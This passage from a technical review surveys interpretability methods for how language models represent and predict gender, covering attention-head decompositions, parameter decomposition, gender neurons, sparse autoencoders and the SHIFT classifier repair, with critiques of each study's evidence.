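| 11::7, piece 0 | herself, her, hers | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.00 |

Heads 9::7 and 10::9 are also the two that Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit has at the last token, so two different searches on similar prompts found the same heads. Head 9::7 has one piece for "he" and another for "they". The "they" piece lowers "they" after both men's and women's names, but more strongly after men's. For the "he" piece, strength times activation is about 1 after a man's name and −4 after a woman's, so it lowers "he" for Mary much more than it raises "he" for David.

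Head 11::7 has by far the strongest piece in the table. It raises feminine words almost equally after men's and women's names, and its mask is practically zero. Ahmad and colleagues correctly conclude that the piece carries no information that distinguishes the genders, but the mask doesn't show that it has no effect. The method replaces the piece's activation with the value from a prompt of the other gender. The two values are nearly the same, so the replacement changes almost nothing, and the method would prune the piece however much it affects the output. A constant boost to "her" could still greatly affect how often the model writes feminine pronouns overall.

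### Why the swap needs amplifying

To test whether the pieces control the pronoun, the researchers replaced each gendered piece's activation $a_k$ with its average over prompts of the other gender, $a'_k$. They added the resulting change to the final vector at the last token:

$$s \sum_k \sigma_k\,(a'_k - a_k)\, v_k$$

With $s = 1$, this is the average change that a name of the other gender would produce. They also amplified it by a factor of up to 20. In the table, the logit difference is the expected pronoun's logit minus the other pronoun's, and the flip rates include only prompts where the model originally gave the expected pronoun.

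| Amplification $s$ | Masculine prompts, logit difference | Flipped to " she" | Feminine prompts, logit difference | Flipped to " he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

*Beyond Components* reports that such interventions flip pronouns with perfect accuracy, but for feminine prompts they do so only at an amplification of 5 or more. Without amplification, the swap hardly ever turns " she" into " he".

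The averages suggest that the contrast between 83.5% and 4.7% comes from a shift in the reported logits rather than a difference in how the model treats the two genders. Going from $s = 1$ to $s = 2$ moves the logit difference by 2.7 in both groups. If the first step had the same effect, the masculine prompts would end up at −0.2 and the feminine ones at 0.1, both close to even odds. The reported values are both about 0.9 closer to " she" than that. The same 0.9 shift appears when the researchers swap only the "he" pieces or only the "she" pieces, although those swaps are much smaller, so it doesn't seem to come from the swap. Perhaps they computed the logits slightly differently with and without the intervention.

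The gap between masculine and feminine prompts is about 5.4 (2.53 + 2.84), so if 2.7 is the true effect, the pieces account for about half of it. Amplification is necessary because the other half still favours the original pronoun. Some of that half presumably comes from MLP layers, which the swap does not change. Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit includes MLPs 10 and 11 at the last token. The swap is also made after the last layer, so it misses anything these heads contribute through later components.

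The flips at high amplification are weak evidence, because adding enough of any vector that raises " she" just before the unembedding will eventually make " she" the top prediction. The strong feminine piece of head 11::7 would probably flip masculine prompts too, even though it doesn't distinguish David from Mary. A logit difference of −42 also means odds of about $10^{18}$ to 1, which no name would produce. The unamplified result is more modest but more informative, since it shows that a few pieces in a few heads directly supply about half of the preference.

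SVD also isn't guaranteed to separate a head into the model's own features, and *Beyond Components* acknowledges that assuming it does has no formal justification. SVD splits one matrix at a time and forces the pieces to be at right angles, whether or not the model's features are. For example, the two "she" pieces in head 10::9 could be halves of a single gender feature, since their activations rise and fall together.

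### Rank-one subcomponents and causal importance

The researchers behind *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, learn the pieces instead. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Like an SVD piece, a subcomponent reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. But subcomponents don't have to be at right angles to each other, a matrix can have more of them than it has rows, and one subcomponent can span all the heads in a layer. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), found about 10,000 subcomponents that the model uses, of which about 205 matter at any one token.

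Whether a subcomponent matters is measured by its causal importance, a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that a second network predicts for each subcomponent at each token. A value of 1 means that the model can't do without the subcomponent there. A value of 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, alone or together with other unimportant subcomponents, should leave the output unchanged. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask

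$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Important subcomponents stay fully on, and unimportant ones can take any value. Training draws some values of $r$ at random. It gets others from an adversary, an optimiser that looks for the combination that damages the output most.

Requiring that any combination of the unimportant parts can be deleted is much stricter than requiring that all of them can be deleted together. Suppose one subcomponent raises the logit of " her" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that only deletes them together would classify both as unimportant. An adversary would delete only the first, which lowers the logit by 2, so both count as important under VPD.

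The decomposition is far from perfect. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with some causal importance, the model predicted text only about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives " her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are important somewhere in this prompt, but many help predict other words. The researchers therefore searched, again with an adversary, for a smaller set that keeps the probability of " her" high at this position. They found a graph of 150 subcomponents and used gradients to estimate the strength of the connections between them. The two largest positive contributions to " her" come from separate pathways.

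The gender pathway starts with two subcomponents of the layer 0 MLP that process "princess". One of these responds to women's names and text about women, but also to some unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones. A value subcomponent in the attention of layer 3, the last layer, then reads the gender signal, and an output subcomponent in the same layer writes it at the position of "lost". Removing this output subcomponent from the full model changes the top prediction from " her" to " his". This is stronger evidence that the subcomponent affects the pronoun than its place in the graph, because the rest of the model was working normally.

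The query and key subcomponents on this route are active on almost every token. They are part of the model's general mechanism for attending to the previous token, so they don't seem to select specifically for people. The model gets the gender from "princess" because that word comes just before "lost". In a sentence such as "The princess who lived by the sea lost", the same route would presumably carry information about "sea", and the model would need another route for gender. Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit also begins by moving gender to the next token, from the name to " is", so both findings may depend on short sentences.

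The verb pathway starts at "lost" and doesn't involve gender. It runs through the MLPs of layers 0 and 2, where some subcomponents respond to verbs, and ends in a subcomponent that the paper links to object pronouns. That label isn't quite accurate, because the same pathway appears in the graph for "The prince lost his crown", and "his" is never an object pronoun. The subcomponent may respond to verbs that often come before a pronoun. Patching from "princess" to "prince" would miss this pathway, since "lost" is the same in both prompts. The search found it because it rewarded " her" over every other word.

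For the same reason, most of the graph isn't specific to gender. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess's graph, 95 appear at the same positions in the prince's, which has 160. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the 150 as the set required to predict " her" instead of " his". That is too strong, because the verb pathway and many other subcomponents help to predict either pronoun, although the gender pathway is absent from the prince's graph.

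### Six subcomponents that beat the model

The researchers repeated the search without an adversary and got a much simpler graph, with only six subcomponents that are almost exactly the strongest ones in the two pathways. The table compares the two graphs. Under random masking, the subcomponents outside the graph take random values, and under adversarial masking they take the most damaging values the adversary can find.

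| Probability of " her" | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Only the graph switched on | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masking | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masking | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph does very well by the usual standard. It uses six subcomponents out of thousands, has a clear interpretation, and predicts " her" more confidently than the full model does. It even predicts " her" after "The lady lost". But it outperforms the model because deleting everything else also deletes the subcomponents that favour other words. The six can produce " her" but can't suppress those other words, so the prediction fails once the adversary switches some of the deleted subcomponents back on. Random masking doesn't reveal this problem. A search with random masks but no adversary found 14 subcomponents, and their probability for " her" also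 fell below 0.0005 when tested against the adversary.

The 150-subcomponent graph isn't complete either. Adversarial masking lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443, and the paper concludes that some relevant computation is still missing. The paper also doesn't try to explain all 150 subcomponents, and the two pathways are the most readable part of a larger calculation.

In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say these results cast some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find. Those methods typically test a single configuration, with everything outside the subnetwork switched off or replaced at once. ACDC, EAP-IG, the head masks of Chintam and colleagues and the singular-direction masks in *Beyond Components* all fit this description.

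The warning applies only in part to those pronoun circuits, because the pruned parts are replaced with their values from another prompt, not deleted. A component that raises " the" equally after Mary and John keeps doing so, and pruning can't improve the score by removing its effect. But two pruned parts that push gender in opposite directions can still cancel, so replacing both at once can leave the score unchanged. A stricter test would let an adversary choose the Mary or John value for each edge outside the circuit. Until a circuit passes such a test, its faithfulness score is evidence that the circuit can produce the pronoun, but not that the rest of the model plays no part.

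### How strict should the adversary be?

Adversarial masks can also be an unfair test. If 100 unused subcomponents each shift the logit of " her" by 0.1, half of them up and half down, their effects cancel, and under random masks their total stays close to zero. An adversarial mask that keeps the 50 negative ones and deletes the 50 positive ones lowers the logit by 5, although none of them has anything to do with pronouns.

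VPD's training limits this by making the adversary use the same masks on many texts, so it can't exploit the noise in a single one. That isn't possible with one prompt about a princess, so the researchers let the adversary control only subcomponents that were already important somewhere in the prompt. They also gave it only four optimisation steps, and a longer search would probably lower the 0.443. For the decomposition as a whole, the KL divergence from the original model rises from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. The paper doesn't settle how much robustness is enough, so 0.443 is more useful for comparison with the six-subcomponent graph than as a measure of how much of the computation the 150 subcomponents capture.

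It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They gave a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and one text that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time for VPD's subcomponents, no better than guessing, and 62% of the time for their own method, which ties each piece of a matrix to a pattern in Gemma's activations. This may be a harsh test of VPD, which its developers designed to decompose a whole model at once. But Cao and colleagues also left VPD's ablation losses out of their own method after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. The resulting pieces are easier to interpret, but they aren't tested against an adversary during training.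 Cao and colleagues have used their method to trace how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but not yet how a model chooses a pronoun.

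## Gender neurons and sparse features

An MLP layer is already divided into neurons, whereas the parts of a weight matrix have to be found with a decomposition method. A "gender neuron" can be a neuron that fires on gendered text or one whose output makes gendered words more likely, and some neurons fit only one of these definitions.

### Firing and writing

Neuron $k$ adds $c_k(x)\,v_k$ to the residual stream, where the output vector $v_k$ is fixed and the coefficient $c_k(x)$ depends on the text. The Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector gated by context.

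In GPT-2 the coefficient is never far below zero. Llama and many other newer models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron has two sets of input weights:

$$c_k(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x)$$

The SiLU function is almost zero for very negative inputs and almost equal to its input for large positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can make the coefficient strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of $v_k$ instead of adding one. A single neuron can therefore make " she" more likely in one text and " he" more likely in another.

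Researchers learn what makes a neuron fire by running the model on a lot of text and reading the passages where the neuron's coefficient is largest. They often learn what the neuron writes by using the logit lens, which multiplies $v_k$ by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The logit lens skips all later layers, so it works best for neurons near the end of the model.

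A neuron can respond to gender without promoting gendered words. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes a neuron in layer 19 whose top tokens are all professions. Its coefficient is 3.39 after "A woman works as a" but only 0.14 after "A man works as a". Judged by its firing on these prompts, it is a gender neuron, but a search for neurons that promote " she" or "woman" would miss it, even though it may matter a great deal for occupational bias.

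*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of the opposite kind. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the model's score for "John" both in a text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

### Estimating a neuron's effect

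Neither reading establishes that a neuron affects a given prediction. Patching it would, but Llama-3.1-8B has more than 450,000 MLP neurons. Researchers therefore estimate the effects with integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG. For a neuron with coefficient $a$ in the Mary run and $a'$ in the John run, the estimated effect of the patch on the logit difference $D$ is

$$(a' - a)\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\right|_{\,a' + \frac{k}{N}(a - a')}$$

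This version blends the neuron's own coefficient, whereas EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this version with $N = 10$ because a single gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers. The calculation covers all the neurons in a layer at once, so the amount of computation depends on the number of layers, not the number of neurons. Veloso and Schütze also rank neurons by integrated gradients.

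Without a second prompt, researchers usually set $a'$ to zero, which can give quite different results for a neuron whose coefficient can be positive or negative. If the coefficient is −0.4 for one gender and 0.4 for the other, swapping the genders changes it by 0.8, but deleting the neuron changes it by only 0.4. Deletion therefore captures half of the neuron's contribution to the contrast.

### Neurons for "nurse" and "guard"

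Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, studied Llama-7B, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Llava-7B. They thought gradient methods too expensive for models of this size, although Veloso and Schütze have since used them on an 8B model. Instead they scored each neuron by how much its output raises the log probability of a target word $w$ when the unembedding is applied immediately:

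$$\log p(w \mid h + c_k v_k) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream before the neuron's contribution. This score finds neurons that write the answer, mostly in later layers. They also scored "attention neurons", the individual coordinates inside a head. To find earlier MLP neurons that supply the answer, they looked for neurons whose output vectors have large dot products with the input weights of the chosen attention neurons.

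In Llama-7B, "woman" was the 15th most likely next token after "The nurse is a", and "man" was the 109th. After "The guard is a", "man" was 4th and "woman" 189th. The table gives the coefficients of four neurons that ranked highly for both prompts.

| Neuron | Tokens it raises when positive | "The nurse is a" | "The guard is a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 11, neuron 17 | herself, woman, actress | 0.15 | −0.04 |
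| MLP layer 14, neuron 6938 | himself, male, boy | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Head 18::7, neuron 56 | himself, gentleman, Mr | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| MLP layer 20, neuron 3114 | herself, mother, woman | 1.09 | −0.03 |

All four change sign, each favouring "woman" for the nurse and "man" for the guard. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that early MLP neurons respond to the occupation, attention neurons carry the result to the last position, and deeper MLP neurons amplify it there.

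The attention neuron finding should be interpreted with some caution. Rotating the coordinates inside a head and undoing the rotation in its output weights doesn't change what the head does, so there is no strong reason to expect gender to be represented by a single coordinate, as it seems to be here. MLP neurons don't have this problem, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

Some of the other highest-scoring neurons fire on the token marking the start of the text, so they can't hold information about the nurse or the guard, who come later in the prompt. Yu and Ananiadou call these general neurons. Switching off two of them in layer 2 reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic. The model's answer to "3+5=" changed from 8 to 1.

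The scoring method selected these neurons because it gives a high score to any neuron that makes "woman" more likely, even one that makes common words more likely in general. Patching from the guard prompt into the nurse prompt would have excluded them, since their coefficients are identical in both runs. The ten neurons with the highest average scores were among the 300 most important in over 60% of 1,000 test sentences, which Yu and Ananiadou take as evidence that different cases of gender bias share neurons. Part of this overlap has nothing to do with gender, because both general neurons were in the top ten.

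### What editing the neurons changed

Yu and Ananiadou chose which neurons to edit from 150 candidates. They excluded those that act at the start token, switched off the rest one at a time, and kept 50 based on how this affected gender bias and arithmetic. The table compares the edited Llama-7B with other versions of the model. StereoSet's combined score is higher for models that use sensible language and show no preference for stereotypes. The WinoGender gap measures how differently the model scores paired sentences that differ in gender.

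| Llama-7B | StereoSet (higher is better) | WinoGender gap (lower is better) | Reading comprehension | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| 50 filtered neurons edited | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 unfiltered neurons edited | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| 50 neurons with largest coefficients edited | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuned on reversed stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

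The filtered edit did almost no damage, but it reduced the WinoGender gap by only 15%, and by 9% in Vicuna-7B. Fine-tuning reduced the gap by a third in Llama-7B but lowered reading comprehension by eight points. The unfiltered edit has the best StereoSet score in the table, but the edited model can barely do arithmetic, which makes its bias score hard to interpret. In Vicuna, editing the neurons with the largest coefficients cut the gap from 1.16 to 0.13, but accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell to 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

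None of the benchmarks tests factual gender directly. This matters because the neurons in the earlier table raise the probability of words like "mother", "herself" and "boy". Switching them off might make the model less likely to call a nurse a woman, but also less reliable at identifying a sister as one.

### Does a neuron write one concept at a time?

Researchers largely moved away from neurons because many seemed to fire on unrelated inputs. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to mix them. If superposition were the full explanation, a neuron whose output represents "woman" might also represent something else, and editing it would affect both.

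Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute rather than when they fire. Their readout, the J-lens, accounts for the effect of later layers by averaging derivatives over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A neuron that contributes only one concept at once may contribute a different one in another text, especially if its coefficient changes sign. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for an early image model that had led much of the field to accept it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the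 others, though some do mix several.

These results make it more reasonable to expect that editing a gender neuron won't do much unrelated damage, but they don't imply that only a few neurons carry gender. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. None of this work is specifically about gender.

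### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate mixed concepts by learning a new set of directions. It is a small network trained on activations from the language model, whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

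ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero on each token. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

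Suppose a "female" feature has direction (1, 0) and a "nurse" feature has direction (0.6, 0.8). A text about a woman who is a nurse might give the activation

$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$$

The dot product with (1, 0) is 2.6, of which 0.6 comes from "nurse". A suitable encoder would return 2 and 1, keeping gender separate from occupation, but training doesn't guarantee this. If nearly all nurses in the training text are women, a single feature for female nurses may be the sparser solution.

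As with neurons, the texts that activate an SAE feature may not match the feature's effect on the model's output. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, then check the name by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested a Qwen feature whose top texts were disclaimers about being an AI. Adding a large amount of it replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative, philosophical style. A feature labelled "female" could be similarly misnamed. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A readable label therefore needs support from some other test.

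### Finding a circuit of features

Marks and colleagues look for circuits made of SAE features instead of heads or neurons:

1. Replace each activation in the model with its SAE reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. The sum equals the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change.
2. Treat every feature and every error term as a separate node, and estimate its effect on the output with integrated gradients.
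3. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects of the connections between those nodes in a similar way, and keep the strong ones.

In circuits built from sparse features, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. In circuits built from neurons, explaining half of the behaviour took about 1,500 nodes for Pythia-70M and 50,000 for Gemma-2-2B. These figures exclude the first third of each circuit, because early components respond to particular words that didn't recur in the test sentences.

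The comparison seems to contradict *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which finds that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. Much of the conflict may come from different uses of the word "neuron". Marks and colleagues use it for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream, which have no nonlinearity of their own. Their result is a good reason not to interpret residual stream coordinates, but a weaker reason not to interpret the hidden units inside an MLP.

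### Repairing a classifier with SHIFT

The gender experiment in the same paper tests whether feature labels are useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier that detected only gender would have classified every biography correctly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

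In SHIFT, their repair method, a person looks through the classifier's feature circuit and switches off whatever seems irrelevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia-70M's circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma-2-2B's. Many were obviously about gender, such as features that promote feminine words in women's biographies. The researchers could then retrain the final classification step, still using only biographies of male professors and female nurses.

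In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as a man and "nurse" as a woman. It should be 50%. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
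| Random features off | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
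| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The original Pythia classifier's predictions matched gender more often (87.4%) than profession (61.9%), the intended target. It identified the profession correctly for 99.3% of male professors and female nurses, but for only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. Because the test groups are equal in size, the second figure can be calculated as the profession accuracy minus the gender accuracy plus 50 points. After SHIFT and retraining, accuracy was 95.1% on male professors and female nurses and 91.1% on female professors and male nurses.

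The retrained classifiers do about as well as ones trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT used no examples of male nurses. This is strong evidence that the labels were good enough for the purpose, and the random-feature control rules out a general benefit from deleting features. The strongest competitor is the concept bottleneck, which restricts the classifier's input to how closely a text matches a list of concepts. On Gemma, it beats the version of SHIFT without retraining by a wide margin.

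The comparison with neurons is less fair. The researchers removed as many neurons as features, although their own circuits suggest that a behaviour involves many more neurons than features. The neurons were again single coordinates of activations.

SHIFT stops one classifier from relying on gender, but the activations may still contain it. The method leaves the reconstruction errors in place, and a new classifier trained to detect gender might find it there, much as Gonen and Goldberg recovered gender from "debiased" word embeddings.

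### One axis or two features?

Yu and Ananiadou's neurons seem to represent gender along an axis, with positive values for one gender and negative values for the other. SAE features can't do this because their activations are never negative. Even if a model stored gender as one signed number, an SAE would need at least two features to describe it, one for each end of the axis. So finding separate "female" and "male" features is not evidence that the model represents the two genders separately.

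Other methods also build in an assumption about whether gender is one concept or two. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) treats the change from masculine to feminine as a single shift, whereas *NEAT* (2025) defines male and female stereotypes as two concepts and selects a set of neurons for each.

The forum post *Micro-experiment* looked at whether Gemma-2-2B treats people as men by default, using attribution graphs for "Mary was a young" and "John was a young". An attribution graph traces an output back through sparse features and estimates how much each contributes. Among the features that contributed substantially to the output, gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation for "woman" and 28.8% for "man". The rest came from features for "young" and for people in general.

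Steering was also asymmetric. Pushing the female features by a factor of −0.1 changed "woman" to "man", but pushing the male features by −0.5 or −1.0 never produced a feminine noun. The post suggests that maleness is the default in Gemma and that female features have to override it.

This is a small, informal experiment with two names, one sentence and a measure that the post treats as provisional. The choice of nouns may also have affected the result, because "man", unlike "woman", can refer to people in general. Repeating the experiment with pronouns and more names would be easy.

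Even if the result holds up, it doesn't settle the question about axes. Suppose the logit of "woman" minus the logit of "man" is $3g - 2$, where $g$ is 1 for Mary, −1 for John and 0 when nothing indicates gender. The difference is +1 for Mary and −5 for John. Setting $g$ to zero makes it −2 for both, which changes Mary's noun to "man" but doesn't change John's. This model has only one axis, and its masculine default comes from the constant, −2.

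Neutral text would better distinguish a single gender axis from separate masculine and feminine features. On a single axis, a sentence about "the person" should lie between sentences about Mary and John. If the model has separate features, the neutral sentence should be near zero on both, and the sentence about John should also be near zero on the feminine one. The hints from the four Llama-7B neurons are mixed. The attention neuron is almost symmetrical, with values of −0.41 and 0.38, but the layer 20 neuron has a value of 1.09 for the nurse and is almost inactive for the guard. The "he" and "she" pieces of GPT-2 small's heads take both signs, but they move two to four times as far from zero after women's names as after men's.

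*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) uses feminine, masculine and neutral versions of thousands of sentences to look for neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that are more active on one category than on the other two. Most were in the earliest layers, whereas the gender features in the Gemma graphs were mainly in the last four to six. This may again be the difference between responding to gendered words and helping to produce them, since neurons that respond to the word "she" can be in a model's first layers.

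On one of the two datasets, Qwen had many more feminine neurons than masculine or neutral ones, as might be expected if the model treats masculine as the default. But the method assigns each neuron to at most one category. It would count a neuron that is positive for women, negative for men and zero for neutral text as feminine, so it can't detect a signed axis.

You et al. then switched off the neurons for two of the three gender categories and asked the models to rewrite sentences in the third. With Llama, this raised the share of feminine words by 0.89 percentage points and of masculine words by 0.33 on one dataset, but by 0.10 and 0.76 on the other. These effects are small and don't consistently favour either gender. Human raters noticed a larger difference, judging that 94–99% of the rewritten sentences had the intended gender, up from 85–87%.

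Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a masculine default in an LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that transformers replaced. They separated the influence of the input words from that of the network's own constants, and showed that feminine pronouns depended more on evidence in the text. The masculine default is much like the constant of −2 in the example.

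Behaviour in newer models varies. In Yu and Ananiadou's tests, the masculine version of a sentence was more predictable for Llama2-7B with 97.5% of personality traits, but for Llava-7B with only 51.5% of colours. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) measured how often ten chat models attribute a stereotyped phrase to the opposite gender. A model with a masculine default should attribute feminine phrases to men more often than masculine phrases to women. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did so. Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, though Claude's result was less robust, and the other five showed no significant difference. Alignment training may have hidden or reversed a default in some of these models, so their answers are only indirect evidence of how they represent gender internally.

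## Whether names, pronouns, nouns and stereotypes share one representation

If a model has a single gender feature, researchers can find it with one kind of prompt and expect it to affect the model's predictions on others. The direction the model uses to predict " she" for "Mary" would also help explain why it predicts " she" for a nurse, and "nurse" for Mary. Dunefsky and Cohan concluded roughly this about GPT-Neo-1.3B, saying that it uses the same features to predict pronouns and occupations from a name.

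If language models generally use one representation of gender for names, pronouns, nouns and stereotypes, the directions behind different predictions should be nearly parallel, and the same components should carry them. Changing the direction found for one task should also change predictions in another, and these results should hold across models. The evidence on these points comes from separate studies, which mostly used different models and prompts.

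### From names to occupations

Dunefsky and Cohan measured occupational bias with an observable that adds three logits and subtracts three others:

$$\ell_{\text{nurse}} + \ell_{\text{teacher}} + \ell_{\text{secretary}} - \ell_{\text{programmer}} - \ell_{\text{engineer}} - \ell_{\text{doctor}}$$

On prompts such as "My friend [NAME] is an excellent", it averaged 5.01 for women's names and −2.95 for men's.

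Dunefsky and Cohan used path patching on a single pair of prompts to find the paths that mattered. These started at the name and ran through head 6::6 and then head 9::1, and some began one step earlier, at the MLP of layer 1. After 9::1 the paths spread through many later components, but their feature vectors at the name were all similar. The cosine similarity between these vectors and the one for " she" minus " he" on the path 6::6 → 9::1 → 13::11 was 0.966 for paths that start at 6::6 and 0.977 for paths that start at the MLP.

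One test of whether the occupation vector predicts behaviour put 100 women's names and 100 men's names into three sentence frames, giving 600 prompts. The name's position along the vector predicted the measured behaviour with an $r^2$ of 0.88. However, the average scores for women's and men's names are eight points apart, so any vector that separates the two groups will do fairly well. A correlation among women's names alone would be a stricter test.

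Dunefsky and Cohan also searched about a million tokens of ordinary text for those that score highest and lowest on the vector. The highest were mostly women's names, such as Rita, Catherine and Mary, and name endings such as "ine" and "ia". The lowest were generally masculine nouns such as "husband", "brother" and "son", along with "his" and "male", rather than men's names. They treat this as a sanity check, but it also suggests that a vector computed for names responds to nouns, pronouns and explicit gender words, at least at the masculine end.

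The lopsidedness may arise because the vector combines "feminine" with "is a first name" rather than representing gender alone. Women's names would then score high on both, masculine nouns low on both, and men's names in between.

### Two heads in common

The cosines may also be high partly because both vectors come from working backwards through the same two heads. In the earlier example, a single head that amplified one number gave two perpendicular vectors a cosine of 0.98, and a second such head would raise it to 0.9998.

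The published comparison doesn't include a control that uses an unrelated observable, such as " Monday" minus " Friday", on the same path. If that observable's vector also had a cosine of 0.9 or more with the pronoun vector, the 0.966 would be weak evidence of a shared gender representation.

The same paper also includes a causal test, which gives stronger evidence. For each pair of a man's name and a woman's name, Dunefsky and Cohan moved the activation for the man's name along the occupation vector to the position of the woman's name, the same one-dimensional swap as in DAS. They also tried moving it twice as far.

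| Average score | Men's names | Women's names | Men's names, swapped | Men's names, moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation observable | −2.95 | 5.01 | −0.55 | 4.88 |
| " she" minus " he" | −5.14 | 5.04 | not reported | 4.88 |

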